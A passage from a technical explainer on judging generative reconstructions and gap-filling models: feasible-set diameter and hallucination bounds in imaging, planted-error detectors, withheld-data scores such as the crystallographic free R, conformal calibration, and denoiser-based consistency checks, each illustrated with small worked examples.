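Measuring uncertainty by the null space alone overestimates it. The object (−100, 110) also has an average of 5, but no image has pixels like that. Iagaru and colleagues therefore consider only realistic objects, such as those resembling real brain scans. Their feasible set contains every realistic object that could have produced the data with noise no larger than a fixed bound. The set's diameter is the greatest distance between any two objects in it.

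In the two-pixel example, suppose that any pair of values between 0 and 10 is realistic and that there is no noise. The feasible set for a reading of 5 is then the line from (0, 10) to (10, 0), with a diameter of √200, or about 14.1. If the second pixel were always 4 brighter than the first, only (3, 7) would fit and the diameter would be zero. How much a single measurement leaves undetermined therefore depends on what else is known about the objects.

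Time series with a known rule behave the same way. Wichitwechkarn and colleagues set three tasks in which the rule links the three quantities at each time step.

- With two complete curves given, 24 entries are missing. The rule supplies 24 equations, and there is one correct answer.
- With one complete curve given, 48 entries are missing and the rule still supplies 24 equations, so 24 values remain free.
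- With the first half of all three curves given, 36 entries are missing. The rule supplies 12 equations for them, so again 24 values remain free.

A large feasible set can even make a model look better. Wichitwechkarn and colleagues compared their diffusion model with a baseline that always returns the training mean. The model's relational error averaged about 5% of the baseline's on forecasts and about 20% on the other two tasks. They suggest that the error was lower on forecasts because the model was free to choose any values that obey the rule. But a forecast can obey the rule perfectly and still be far from what later happens.

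### When a good fit and close agreement are both misleading

Iagaru and colleagues use the word "decoder" for any method that turns data into one or more reconstructions. A decoder is consistent if every reconstruction would reproduce the data to within the noise bound, ε. They define hallucination as the transfer of a false detail, d. The true object is x, but the decoder's outputs gather around x + d, which also looks realistic. The detail might be a cyst the patient does not have, or the absence of one the patient does have.

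One of their results is that a false detail added by a consistent decoder can change the noise-free data by at most 2ε, where ε is the bound on the noise. If the true average of the two pixels is 5 and the noise is at most 0.1, the reading is at most 5.1. A consistent reconstruction must have an average within 0.1 of the reading, so its average is at most 5.2. The false detail can therefore raise the average by at most 0.2, which is twice the bound. A larger change would make the reconstruction inconsistent, which a check of the residual would detect.

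The limit applies to how much the detail changes the data, not to the detail itself. For example, if two pixels go from (3, 7) to (8, 2), each changes by 5 but their average stays the same.

Iagaru and colleagues conclude that a consistent decoder with realistic and sufficiently concentrated outputs must hallucinate on some feasible truth, at any size below half the diameter of the feasible set. Let p and q be the two feasible objects that are farthest apart, so that the distance between them is the diameter D. Suppose the decoder returns a tight cluster of outputs around some realistic object z. If z were closer than D/2 to both p and q, then p and q would be less than D apart. At least one of them, say p, is therefore D/2 or more from z. Since p fits the data, it could be the truth. In that case the outputs would fit the data and agree with one another, but z would be wrong by at least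 D/2.

If a decoder always returns (4, 6) for a reading of 5, its residual and spread are both zero. But if the truth is (10, 0), the error is about 8.5, which is more than 7.1, half the diameter. The answer with the smallest worst-case error is (5, 5), which is 7.1 away from both ends of the line, so no decoder, however well trained, can guarantee a smaller error from this reading.

A small residual and a small spread, even together, do not prove an answer correct, but the theorem does not show how often such an answer is wrong. If (10, 0) occurs once in a million objects, a decoder that never returns it will almost always be right, and its narrow spread will be justified. The feasible set also includes objects that fit only if the noise was as large as the bound allows, however unlikely that is. The theorem can fairly be called pessimistic for these reasons, but the unlikely members of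 the feasible set matter most to doctors, who often order a scan to look for something rare, and to the farm operator, who has asked about a growth curve that is rare by design.

The conclusion does not apply to a decoder that fails one of its conditions. The decoder's outputs can spread across the feasible set, so that they do not all share the same false detail, though whether real generators spread their outputs widely enough is a question for experiments. The decoder can also return a blurred compromise that nobody would mistake for a real object. Otherwise, Iagaru and colleagues write, the remedy is to change the problem so that fewer objects fit the data. Taking more measurements would do this.

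High accuracy can cause hallucination. Suppose a network perfectly reproduces scans with a certain small cyst, and the cyst changes the data by less than the noise does. A healthy patient can then produce the same data, and the network will draw the cyst in that patient's scan too. *The troublesome kernel* (2020) proved a result of this kind for linear operators. Iagaru and colleagues extend it to nonlinear operators and add a converse. If a consistent decoder with realistic outputs transfers a detail to an object that lacks it, the decoder must be this accurate on the object that has it. Running the decoder on a known scan that contains the detail therefore tests for the danger without requiring the truth about a new patient.

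Adding noise to the training data is a common way to make networks stable, but Iagaru and colleagues point out that it does not prevent hallucinations. If small changes in the data hardly alter a network's output, the network gives nearly the same answer for all the truths that noise could make indistinguishable in the data.

### Estimating how much the data leave open

Nobody can list every realistic brain scan, so Iagaru and colleagues estimate the diameter from a dataset. They apply the forward operator to every object in it, keep those whose simulated data match the actual data to within the noise bound, and find the two that are farthest apart.

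Suppose the dataset contains the pairs (3, 7), (4, 6), (9, 1) and (2, 5), and the scanner reads 5. The first three pairs match. The two farthest apart are (3, 7) and (9, 1), at a distance of about 8.5, so every decoder has a worst-case error of at least 4.2. The true diameter is 14.1, and the estimate falls short because the dataset lacks the extreme cases. This kind of estimate can be too low but never too high. Iagaru and colleagues prove that it approaches the true value as the dataset grows, provided the samples eventually reach every part of the realistic set. If no pair matches the reading, the user learns nothing about the diameter.

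Iagaru and colleagues tested the theory on three imaging tasks. In the simplest, they shrank handwritten digits from 28 × 28 pixels to 12 × 12 and trained three copies of a network to restore them. One copy had no noise in its data, and the other two had noise vectors of length 0.3 and 0.6. The closest pairs of shrunken digits in the dataset are only 0.2 to 0.4 apart, so this noise is large enough to make some digits indistinguishable. On the first 100 test images, which they checked by eye, the network trained without noise produced no hallucinations. The one trained with noise of length 0.3 produced some, and the one trained with noise of length 0.6 produced more and worse ones.

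In one of these cases, a 4 came back as a 9 that was consistent with the data. They then took the data that the false 9 would have produced and added noise to it in 50 different ways. Every reconstruction was consistent and was closer to the 9 than to the 4. A user who checked only the fit and the agreement would have accepted the wrong digit. (All three networks had trained without any 1s, 3s or 4s, which might seem to explain the mistake. But the network without noise had the same gap in its training and restored those digits accurately.)

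Iagaru and colleagues used more than 16,500 brain-scan slices to simulate scans eight times faster than normal. Their search for matching pairs failed, because even the most similar data from any two slices differed by more than noise would explain. They therefore made their own pairs by taking a detail from one scan, removing the part that would have changed the data, and blending the rest into another scan. If the result looks realistic, it is a second image that could be the true one for practically the same data.

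With this method, they added and removed blood vessels and added a pineal cyst. The altered scans looked realistic, but a U-Net that received their data reconstructed none of the changes, so it would have missed the cyst in a real patient. Much of a larger abnormality, labelled as a mass, lay in the measured part, and removing that part changed its appearance greatly. A consistent decoder could not have produced the original mass from the other patient's data. The residual can therefore protect against some large false structures, even when it cannot protect against a small cyst.

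For a quantitative test, they swapped the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space in the middle of the brain, in 2,000 scans. They kept 1,686 pairs after discarding those whose data were too different or whose reconstructions were inconsistent. The U-Net's worst-case error was rarely as low as half the distance between the two versions, but it was of the same order. They also discarded scans whose reconstructions were too far off relative to the size of the detail, which makes this agreement weaker evidence.

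The third task was to sharpen satellite images from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5. There were only 179 pairs of images, too few for any two whole images to match. Iagaru and colleagues cut them into more than 160,000 patches, each with 64 coarse values for 1,024 fine ones, and found many matches among these. For one patch in the middle of a forest, a patch of farmland also fitted the coarse data. The errors of a diffusion model reached the theoretical minimum of half the estimated diameter, which suggests it was predicting values near the centre of the feasible set. Iagaru and colleagues interpret this as a way of abstaining from sharp detail.

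An expert can use the same pasting method to check one detail of a reconstruction if the forward operator is known and linear. In one satellite image, Iagaru and colleagues replaced buildings in good condition with dilapidated ones. The new image was realistic and fitted the coarse data, so no decoder could have determined the buildings' condition from that data. When they tried to remove a group of houses in the same way, the houses only became blurred, because the coarse data partly recorded them. A user can therefore trust those houses when they appear in a reconstruction that fits the coarse data.

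### Planting errors to see which ones the score catches

Testing these ideas on real hallucinations is hard because experts disagree about where they are. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by making hallucinations on purpose with their program, HalluGen. It builds on DPS, the sampler that shifts towards a smaller residual after each denoising step.

HalluGen plants an intrinsic error by reversing the shift inside a chosen patch, so that the residual grows there while it keeps shrinking elsewhere. It plants an extrinsic error by reducing the residual everywhere and also pushing the patch away from the true image. The push acts on the pixels and on features extracted by a pretrained network, so it changes the content and not only the brightness. In both cases the push stops for the last ten steps, and ordinary denoising smooths the result. The program then checks each image and tries again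 if the error does not fit the intended category.

Kim and colleagues applied this to 1,450 brain-scan slices. Each slice yielded an ordinary reconstruction, one with intrinsic errors and one with extrinsic errors, for 4,350 images in total. The errors fill one to three patches, each 16 to 24 pixels wide, in an image of 256 × 256. They look convincing enough that two experts who tried to tell HalluGen's images from ordinary reconstructions were right 50.5% of the time.

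Kim and colleagues measured two mean squared errors inside the altered patches. The measurement loss compares the actual data with the data that the reconstruction would have produced. The image loss compares the true image with the reconstruction.

| Output | Measurement loss | Image loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reconstruction | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| Intrinsic error | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| Extrinsic error | 0.003 | 0.041 |

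Intrinsic errors raise the measurement loss more than sixfold, so a threshold on the residual would probably catch them. Extrinsic errors nearly double the image loss but halve the measurement loss, so a user who ranked outputs by residual would place outputs with these errors above ordinary reconstructions.

These figures show that HalluGen works as Kim and colleagues designed it to, but not how often real hallucinations are extrinsic or whether they fall so neatly into two groups. HalluGen pushed the extrinsic errors towards a low residual and rejected attempts that missed the target. In a separate test on 250 cases, the checking step alone raised the image loss of extrinsic errors by more than half and lowered their measurement loss. Real errors have gone through no such selection, and many probably have both a measured part and a null-space part.

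### How a detector can beat chance without the truth

Even if extrinsic errors leave the data unchanged, it seems possible to detect some of them without the true image. Kim and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise hallucinations from just the measured data and the reconstruction. On 702 held-out images, its AUROC was 0.91 for intrinsic errors and 0.77 for extrinsic ones, so a random image with an extrinsic error received a higher score than a random sound image 77% of the time.

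The detector has more to go on than the residual does, because it receives the whole reconstruction, including the null-space part. It could be using several kinds of information:

- It may have learned what brains usually look like. A fold that fits the blurred data may still be unusual for a brain with that overall shape.
- It may recognise traces of the planting, such as a faint seam around a patch or an odd texture inside it. Kim and colleagues blur both inputs before the network analyses them, which removes the finest traces but perhaps not all.
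- It may have noticed that the fit is too good. Extrinsic errors have half the measurement loss of ordinary reconstructions, so an unusually low residual is itself a clue in this dataset.

Only knowledge of anatomy would be of much use outside the dataset. One reason for suspicion is how well the detector did compared with measures that use the true image. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, which averages the squared error over the whole image, had an AUROC of only 0.51 for extrinsic errors. A measure that Kim and colleagues designed to emphasise small local errors reached at most 0.75. The comparison is rough because the test sets differed, but a detector without the true image would not ordinarily be expected to match the best measure that has it.

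Results on real outputs suggest that the detector has learned more than the traces HalluGen leaves. Kim and colleagues labelled 300 reconstructions without planted errors from three other networks, and the detector's AUROC on them was 0.73. However, human labels of hallucinations are unreliable. The real errors were also not sorted into intrinsic and extrinsic, so the detector may have caught mostly those that contradict the data.

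A detector that has learned anatomy can judge only which structures are likely. Suppose the same data fit two structures, one that 80% of such patients have and one that 20% have. A reconstruction that shows the rarer structure will be wrong four times out of five, so a detector that flags it will do better than chance. But when a patient does have the rarer structure and the reconstruction shows it correctly, the detector receives the same inputs and flags it too. HalluGen's dataset contains only healthy adult brains, so a detector trained on it could well mistake a real lesion for a hallucination. To find out which structure a patient has, a doctor needs another measurement that the two structures would affect differently.

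## Testing a model on truth that was withheld from it

That extra measurement does not have to be new. A user can withhold some of the data already collected, let the model work from the rest, and compare its output with the withheld part. For missing data, the procedure has four steps:

1. Hide some of the known entries from the model, in addition to those that are really missing.
2. Generate an output from the remaining entries.
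3. Compare the output with the hidden values.
4. Restore those values, hide others, and repeat until every known entry has had its turn.

The withheld error is the root mean square of these differences. Suppose a thermometer reads 20, 22, 25 and 27 degrees in four successive hours, and the user hides one reading at a time from the model. If the model returns 21, 23, 24 and 29 in their places, the differences are 1, 1, −1 and 2, and the withheld error is √(7/4), or about 1.3 degrees.

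Error on the withheld data has the same formula as prompt error, but it compares the output with values the model never received. A sampler therefore cannot copy those values into its output or steer the output towards them.

A good model can have a large withheld error. In the addition example, the given entries were 1 and 2. If the user hides the 2, the model is given only a = 1, and b could be anything. It might return 1 + 5 = 6, which satisfies the rule but misses the hidden value by 3. The score is most useful for comparing models on the same hidden entries, or when the remaining entries nearly determine the hidden ones.

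Each round also produces a different output from the one the user wants, because it starts from fewer data. The error on the withheld values measures how well the model handles this case, but the final output could still be wrong. To test the final output itself, the user has to leave the withheld values out of it permanently, as crystallographers do.

### The free R-factor

To find the structure of a protein, crystallographers send X-rays through a crystal of it and record the strengths of the diffracted beams, called reflections. They build a model of the atoms, compute the reflections it would produce, and refine the model to improve the match. The traditional measure of fit is the R-value:

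R = Σ | |F_obs| − k · |F_calc| | / Σ |F_obs|

Here F_obs is the measured amplitude of a reflection, F_calc is the amplitude computed from the model, and k puts the two on the same scale. If the measured amplitudes are 100, 60 and 40 and the computed ones are 90, 65 and 45, then R = 20/200 = 0.10. R is about 0.63 for atoms placed at random and about 0.20 for typical structures, according to *R-value and R-free*, an introduction on PDB-101, the Protein Data Bank's teaching site.

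R measures error on the given entries, and refinement lowers it directly. *Model versus experimental data* (Kleywegt, 2006) explains that a crystallographer can reduce R almost at will by adding parameters to the model or discarding data. Crystallographers used to take a value below 0.25 as a sign that a structure was essentially correct. Then researchers deliberately traced a protein chain backwards through its density map, which shows where the electrons are, and still refined this absurd model to a good R. *On vital aid* (Kleywegt, 2009) calls checks against the data used for fitting "weak", because they test only whether the fitting was competent. It calls checks "strong" if they use information that was not used to build the model.

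Axel Brünger proposed such a check in *Free R value* (1992). Before refinement, the crystallographer sets some reflections aside, then calculates the free R by applying the same formula to those alone. Brünger found that the free R correlated highly with the accuracy of the model's phases, the part of the diffraction pattern that detectors do not record. A score on withheld data could indicate the accuracy of these unmeasured phases because they depend on the same atoms as the measured amplitudes.

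A typical free R is about 0.26, a little above the ordinary R, and Brünger advised caution when it exceeds 0.40. The gap between the free R and the ordinary R partly measures overfitting. *Macromolecular structure determination using X-rays, neutrons and electrons*, which describes the widely used Phenix software, treats a rise in the free R while the ordinary R falls as a sign of a problem with the model's parameters or the refinement strategy.

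Crystallographers usually set aside 5–10% of the reflections. CCP4 wiki's *Test set* quotes Brünger's reason for this compromise, which is that a small test set gives a noisy score but a large one leaves less data for fitting the model. The wiki gives the relative error of the free R as 1/√(2n) for n hidden reflections. With 1,000 of them, a free R of 31% is uncertain by about 0.7 percentage points. The same formula applies to the withheld error if the individual errors are independent and Gaussian. The relative error is then 22% for 10 hidden entries and 10% for 50.

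Crystallographers lose little by hiding data because diffraction data are partly redundant, as NIDDK, a US medical research institute, points out. The farm operator has only 24 growth values. Hiding four at a time for six rounds would give 24 errors. If these were independent, the estimate of their typical size would have a relative error of 14%. With the correlation of 0.8 between neighbours assumed earlier, it would be about 29%. Even a precise result would measure only errors in growth, because the operator has no temperatures to hide.

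### How a wrong structure passed

The free R can fail when the hidden data are too similar to the data used for fitting. *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA* (Jeffrey, 2009) examines a bacterial transport protein whose published structures were wrong. An in-house program had flipped a sign in the data, which produced a mirror-image density map. The researchers built a normal protein into this map and also connected the protein's parts in the wrong order.

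The researchers should have taken the high initial free R as a warning, but they attributed it to disorder in the crystal and fitted 16 copies of the molecule at once. This lowered the free R by 7 percentage points, but the gap between it and the ordinary R grew from 7 points to 11. They had also chosen the test reflections at random, although the crystal contained several nearly identical molecules in different positions. Such symmetry links many reflections, so fitting some also improves the match to others in the test set. They also left out the weakest data.

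The resulting free R was not unusual for such blurry data, for which published values ranged from 22% to 45%. Five papers on this protein and another protein with the same error were retracted after other researchers' work exposed the mistake. Jeffrey still considers the free R very useful, but "not foolproof". Hiding whole shells of neighbouring reflections instead of scattered ones reduces the bias from symmetry.

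### Scattered points and long gaps

The same problem arises in time series, where a hidden value often has a close neighbour on each side. Many benchmarks for imputation, the filling of gaps in data, nevertheless hide scattered points. *Zeus* (2026) scores its model on both scattered points and continuous blocks, because real sensors can miss a single reading or fail for hours. It hides between 12.5% and 50% of each 192-step series. The block lengths are random, with a mean of 8 steps.

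To see how much this choice can matter, suppose a Gaussian series has a variance of 1 and the same pattern of correlation as before, 0.8 between neighbours. The best possible prediction of a single missing value between two known neighbours has a mean squared error of 0.22. Near the middle of an eight-step gap, the lowest possible error is 0.76. A model tested on scattered points could therefore look more than three times as accurate as it would be in a long outage, even with no fault in the model or the arithmetic.

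Qian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *How Deep is your Guess?*, compared eight neural networks for filling gaps in health records and found that preprocessing and implementation choices changed performance by up to 20%. Published errors on withheld data may therefore not be comparable, even when they come from the same dataset.

### Error on observed values against error on hidden ones

Imputation researchers also use hidden values in training. In *SAITS*, Du, Cote and Liu (2022) train a network on two losses at once. The reconstruction loss is the mean absolute error on the values the network received. For the imputation loss, they hide a random 20% of the observed values in each batch and measure the error on those.

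To show why both losses are needed, they trained a transformer, a network that processes the whole series at once, on each loss separately. The version trained only to reconstruct observed values did so much more accurately than BRITS, an older network that reads the series step by step. But its error on hidden values rose from the start of training and was much larger than BRITS's. Anyone choosing between the two by their error on observed values would have picked the model that was worse at filling in hidden values.

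The version trained only on hidden values had the opposite problem. Its error on the observed values rose during training, though its imputation error was nearly as low as with both losses. Adding the reconstruction loss lowered the imputation error slightly, so accuracy on the observed values helped somewhat.

This is direct evidence that the two errors can move in opposite directions, but the case is extreme because the first version's training did not penalise bad values in the gaps, and the network could learn to copy the given values. *MSTN* (2025) avoids the problem by computing its training loss only at hidden positions. The diffusion model of Wichitwechkarn and colleagues has no mask marking which entries to copy, so its prompt error may be more informative than the transformer's reconstruction error.

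### When values are missing for a reason

Hidden values are a fair test only if they resemble the ones that are really missing. Statisticians call values "missing completely at random" if the gaps have nothing to do with the data. They call them "missing at random" if the chance of a gap depends only on recorded values, as in a survey where everyone gives their age and older people are less willing to give their income. Otherwise, the values are "missing not at random".

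Näf, Grzesiak and Scornet (2025) argue in *How to rank imputation methods?* that testing an imputation method by hiding known values can mislead even when the gaps are "at random". In their example, each record has three independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. A third of the records lack the first number, whatever its value. The others are either complete or lack the second number, and are more likely to be complete if their first number is large.

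The first number therefore averages 2/3 in the complete records, but 1/2 in the records that lack it. Suppose a tester hides the first number in the complete records and compares two models, one that always predicts 2/3 and one that always predicts 1/2.

| Model's answer | Mean squared error on the hidden values | Mean squared error on the missing values |
|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | 0.056 | 0.111 |
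| Always 1/2 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

The test picks the wrong model. In this example, the tester could correct the bias by also hiding the first number in the records that lack the second. That is not enough in general. Näf and colleagues add an assumption about the gaps, which lets them prove that their own score ranks the true distribution highest.

They also object to the root mean square error because it can favor an average over a realistic value. If a hidden value is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a model that always answers 5 has a mean squared error of 25, while a model that draws 0 or 10 at random, as it should, has an error of 50. They propose the energy score instead, which is half the average distance between two of the model's draws minus the average distance from a draw to the truth. Higher scores are better. The random model gets 2.5 − 5 = −2.5, and the model that always answers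 5 gets 0 − 5 = −5. The energy score is therefore more suitable for generative models, which are supposed to produce realistic values.

Testers can hide only values that were recorded, so they can't check how well a model fills in kinds of values that never were. If a thermometer fails above 40 degrees, every reading a tester can hide is 40 or below, and a model that never predicts more than 40 could score perfectly. Health records have similar gaps. Qian and colleagues report that many clinical variables are predominantly missing not at random; a heart monitor, for example, records nothing while a patient is disconnected for a bath.

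Researchers can imitate such gaps. *Multivariate Time Series Data Imputation via Distributionally Robust Regularization* (2026) includes a test in which extreme values are more likely to be hidden, at rates of 10%, 50% and 90%. This shows how a model performs under one assumed pattern, but researchers still have to guess how the real gaps arose.

*Modeling Information Blackouts in Missing Not-At-Random Time Series Data* (2026) compares two versions of a model for gaps in the readings of 147 traffic detectors in Seattle. The first version assumes the gaps occur at random, and the second uses them as evidence about the traffic. Inside the test blackouts, the first had a root mean square error of 4.264 miles per hour and the second 4.177, an improvement of 2%. These errors could be measured only on known values withheld from the model, so the gain in real blackouts could be larger, smaller or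 absent.

### Places that never have a sensor

Hiding a sensor's reading tests the model only where there are sensors and only for the quantities they measure. *Sparse Reconstruction by Direct Measurement-to-Field Generation in Function Space* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model, DMF-GEN, that receives 32 pressure readings from an ellipse around a wing section. From these it generates the pressure, density and velocity of the surrounding air, as well as the shape of the wing. Hiding a few of the readings would test only the pressure on the ellipse.

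Wang and colleagues instead used 498 test cases with complete fields and withheld everything but the readings from the models. They measured the relative error, the length of the error vector divided by the length of the true vector. For the wing's shape, the error was about 0.11 for DMF-GEN and 0.18 for the best alternative. Readings from the ellipse could not have shown this difference directly.

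Complete fields also let them separate large structures from small ones. In a fluid-flow test, the models received 256 readings and had to fill in a grid of 128 × 128 = 16,384 points, although their training had included no complete fields that fine. All the models recovered the large structures well. For the finest ones, DMF-GEN's output had a median correlation of 0.815 with the truth, and the other three models had 0.368, 0.165 and −0.089. (This limit applies to measurements in general: hiding and predicting one of them says nothing directly about the null space of the full set.)

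### Turning past errors into a bound

The complete field isn't available for a new experiment, but it may be for past cases. Conformal calibration uses the errors on past cases to set a bound on the error in a new one. In the simplest form of the method, the user runs the model on N past cases for which the truth is available, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up. The error in a new case will be no larger than this with probability at least 1 − α.

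With 19 past cases and α = 0.1, the position is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the bound is the 18th smallest error. If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the bound only if it is one of the two largest, which has a probability of 10%. This holds for any distribution of errors and any quality of model, though a bad model has a wide bound. A 90% bound requires at least nine past cases, because with eight the position would be 9, beyond the end of the list.

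In *CHEM*, Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to images. They convert each image into wavelet or shearlet coefficients, numbers that measure how strongly a pattern of a certain size and direction appears at a certain place. Calibration then gives each predicted coefficient an interval that should contain the true coefficient with a probability of at least 1 − α. Their hallucination score is how far the true coefficient falls outside the interval, up to a fixed maximum. If the prediction is 2.0 and the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.5, a true value of 2.3 scores 0 and a true value of 3.1 scores 0.6.

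The conversion makes compact false details easier to detect. If an error of length 6 affects only 4 coefficients, at least one is off by 3 or more. The same error spread evenly over 900 coefficients changes each by only 0.2, which could easily stay inside the intervals. In tests on blurred galaxy images, the score detected false textures in the output of one U-Net. Li and colleagues also found that models with similar accuracy could hallucinate to different degrees, so average error alone would not have been enough to choose between them.

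Computing the CHEM score requires the true image, so it is useful for comparing models on test data. For a new image, the user has only the intervals. With α = 0.01, as in the galaxy tests, the guarantee allows an average of about 100 true values to fall outside the intervals in an image with 10,000 coefficients, and the user does not know which. The guarantee is also an average over cases. If 5% of patients have a rare lesion and a 90% bound fails for every one of them, the bound can still hold for 90% of patients overall.

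The guarantee no longer holds when new cases differ from the calibration set. If the errors are Gaussian and become twice as large, an interval that used to miss 1% of true values misses about 20%, and the new data may not reveal the change. Li and colleagues varied the blur in their tests because instruments differ, and intervals calibrated for one blur are not guaranteed to hold for another.

Calibration has a clear advantage over hiding growth values for the farm operator, because old greenhouse records contain temperatures. The operator can give the model an old growth curve and measure its error on the conditions recorded with it. But other conditions may have produced the same curve, and if the model generated another valid set, the difference would count as an error and widen the bound. The new curve also shows better growth than the recorded curves, so it does not come from the same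 distribution. Calibrating on only the best past seasons would bring the old cases closer to the new one, but the operator could not compute a 90% bound with fewer than nine seasons.

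## The error on the whole output after a second pass through a model

The operator's old greenhouse records have another use. They can train a denoiser, and the operator can then pass a finished answer through it to see how much the answer changes. Wichitwechkarn and colleagues call this change the combined error, because it covers the given and generated entries together. The calculation has four steps:

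1. Take the finished output x̂ and treat all its entries as given, including those the model generated.
2. Add the smallest amount of noise in the diffusion model's schedule.
3. Denoise the list once to get a new list, x′.
4. Compute the root mean square difference between x′ and x̂.

combined error = √[ (1/N) · Σ (x′ᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² ]

The sum covers all N entries (72 for the operator), while prompt error covers only 24. If the output is 3, 5 and 8.3 and the denoiser returns 3.1, 5.1 and 8.2, each entry changes by 0.1, so the combined error is 0.1.

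One denoising step is enough because RePaint overwrites the given entries at every step. When every entry is given, it overwrites the whole list, so the first 999 steps have no effect on the last one.

The calculation needs only the finished list of numbers, so a denoiser can check the output of a different kind of model. Wichitwechkarn and colleagues used theirs to score MOMENT and TIMER, two pretrained time-series models that don't use diffusion and so have no denoising steps to examine. Their denoiser has about 1 million parameters, compared with MOMENT's 385 million.

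The denoiser needs training data from the relevant domain because it learns the rule only from those data. In one of the study's datasets, on road traffic, the third quantity is the sum of the other two, while in another, on electricity use, it is their difference. The triple (5, 3, 8) is valid for traffic, but an ideal denoiser trained on the electricity data would move it to (7, 1, 6), the nearest triple that fits the difference rule, and give it a combined error of 2. Wichitwechkarn and colleagues therefore trained a separate denoiser for each dataset, which took between 2 and 22 hours on one graphics card.

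Using the same network to generate and check an answer is riskier than using separate networks. If the network had wrongly learned a + b + 1 = c, it would answer 4 when given 1 and 2, and the second pass would leave the 4 unchanged.

Combined error can miss changes to the given data that prompt error detects, because it compares the new list with the model's output and not with the original data. If the given entries are 1 and 2 and the model returns 1.5, 2 and 3.5, the output obeys the addition rule, so an ideal denoiser leaves it unchanged apart from the added noise. Prompt error is 0.35. A user can compute both scores, or restore the given values before the second pass. Restoring them here gives 1, 2 and 3.5, which breaks the rule by 0.5 and gets a combined error of 0.17. Neither score can detect an output of 4 + 6 that should have been 3 + 7, since both add up to 10.

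### Where combined error reveals more than prompt error

If the rule is a + b = c and the model is given 1 and 2 but answers 7, the ideal denoiser moves all three entries equally. The two scores are then the same. The scores differ when the entries have unequal weights in the rule.

Under the same rule, 0.1a + 0.1b = c, suppose the given entries are 1 and 2 and the generated entry is 4.3 instead of the correct 0.3. The ideal denoiser moves the triple to the nearest point on the plane of valid triples, along the vector of the rule's weights, (0.1, 0.1, −1). The squared length of this vector is 1.02 and the violation is 4, so the triple moves by 4/1.02 = 3.92 times the vector. This raises each given entry by 0.39 and lowers the generated entry by 3.92, giving (1.39, 2.39, 0.38).

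The prompt error is 0.39. The combined error is √[(0.39² + 0.39² + 3.92²)/3] = 2.29, almost six times as large, because it includes the entry that changed most.

Combined error is also more consistent between tasks. Suppose the model receives b = 2 and c = 0.3 and has to supply a. It answers 41 instead of the correct 1, which again breaks the rule by 4. The ideal correction is the same size as before, so the combined error is still 2.29. But the prompt error rises from 0.39 to 2.79, because c is now one of the given entries. A threshold on prompt error that suits one task would therefore be wrong for the other. Wichitwechkarn and colleagues pool all their tasks when they compute the quartiles for combined error, and this consistency makes the pooling more reasonable.

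The same example shows that the second pass does not repair an answer. The denoiser lowers the wrong entry only from 41 to 40.6, and raises a correct one from 0.3 to 4.2. It finds the nearest valid triple, but the score does not indicate which entry was wrong.

The difference between the scores is greatest when a broken rule involves only generated entries. Suppose the operator's model also generates humidity, and for one hour it returns a vapour pressure deficit that does not match its own temperature and humidity. Growth does not appear in the formula that links these three, so the nearest valid combination has the same growth value. If an ideal denoiser corrected only this mismatch, the combined error would be above zero, but the prompt error would be zero apart from leftover noise, however wrong the deficit was. As a simpler example, suppose b must equal c and the model, given a = 1,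 returns b = 3 and c = 5. The denoiser moves both to 4 and leaves a unchanged, so the prompt error is zero and the combined error is 0.82.

As with prompt error, combining the errors into one number can hide a local fault. The combined error is 1.33 if the addition rule fails by 4 at all 24 time steps, but only 0.27 if it fails by 4 at one of them.

### Rules that hold only approximately

So far the data have obeyed their rule exactly. Measured data usually scatter around a rule, and an ideal denoiser then has to decide how much of a deviation is noise. Wang and Pehlevan (2025), in *An Analytical Theory of Spectral Bias in the Learning Dynamics*, give the answer for Gaussian data. If the data have variance λ in some direction and the added noise has variance σ², the best denoiser keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of the input's deviation from the mean in that direction. (*Spectral Analysis of Diffusion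 Models with Application to Schedule Design* (2025) derives the same result in the notation of the time-series study and identifies it as the Wiener filter, a classic method of removing noise.)

If the data scatter around the rule with standard deviation τ, then λ = τ² in the direction that breaks the rule. The denoiser therefore removes this share of a violation:

share removed = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

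Wichitwechkarn and colleagues set σ to 0.01. The table shows the formula's result for the wrong answer of 4.3, without the random effect of the added noise.

| Scatter around the rule, τ | Share of the violation removed | Combined error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact rule) | 100% | 2.29 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 1.14 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.02 |

A sound output scores about 0.01 from leftover noise alone, so even the last of these scores would stand out a little. But this answer is about 40 times further from the plane than normal data would be. An answer 0.4 from the plane, which is four times the usual scatter when τ = 0.1, would still look suspicious to anyone who knew the rule and its scatter. The ideal denoiser moves that answer by only 0.004, which is too little to distinguish from noise of 0.01.

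An answer that lies z times the usual scatter σ from the rule moves by z · σ/τ, in units of the leftover noise τ in the same direction. A deviation of 4σ is easy to detect when τ = σ but not when τ = 10σ.

Aithal and colleagues use clusters of numbers with a standard deviation of 0.05. A value of 1.4 is eight standard deviations from the nearest cluster centre, at 1, so it is clearly a hallucination. But an ideal denoiser with σ = 0.01 would return about 1.385, a change of only 0.015.

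In all five of their datasets, Wichitwechkarn and colleagues used a formula to compute the third quantity from the other two, so τ is zero, which is the best possible case for the score. But the link between weather and plant growth has a lot of scatter, and even two plants in the same greenhouse grow differently. Good results on exact rules therefore don't show that combined error would detect implausible weather for a given growth curve. Where a rule is exact and known, as with vapour pressure deficit, one can check the output against the formula without a denoiser.

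A user could average the denoised lists over many fresh draws of noise, then measure how far the average has moved. This shrinks the random part of the movement but not the systematic part. With 100 draws, the noise falls by a factor of ten, so the movement of 0.004 becomes four times as large as the remaining noise. This takes 100 runs of the network, still far fewer than generating one output takes. *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (2024) does something similar for satellite images, averaging a one-step reconstruction error over several noise samples. But averaging does not remove the network's own systematic errors, which may well be larger than 0.004.

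A user could also add more noise. At σ = 0.1, the denoiser removes half of a violation when τ = 0.1. But it also removes half of any legitimate variation of that size, so the operator's unusual growth curve might lose the features that make it unusual. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, 2022) avoids choosing a single noise level by reconstructing each input from a range of levels and using all the errors together.

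### Whether a real denoiser has learned the rule

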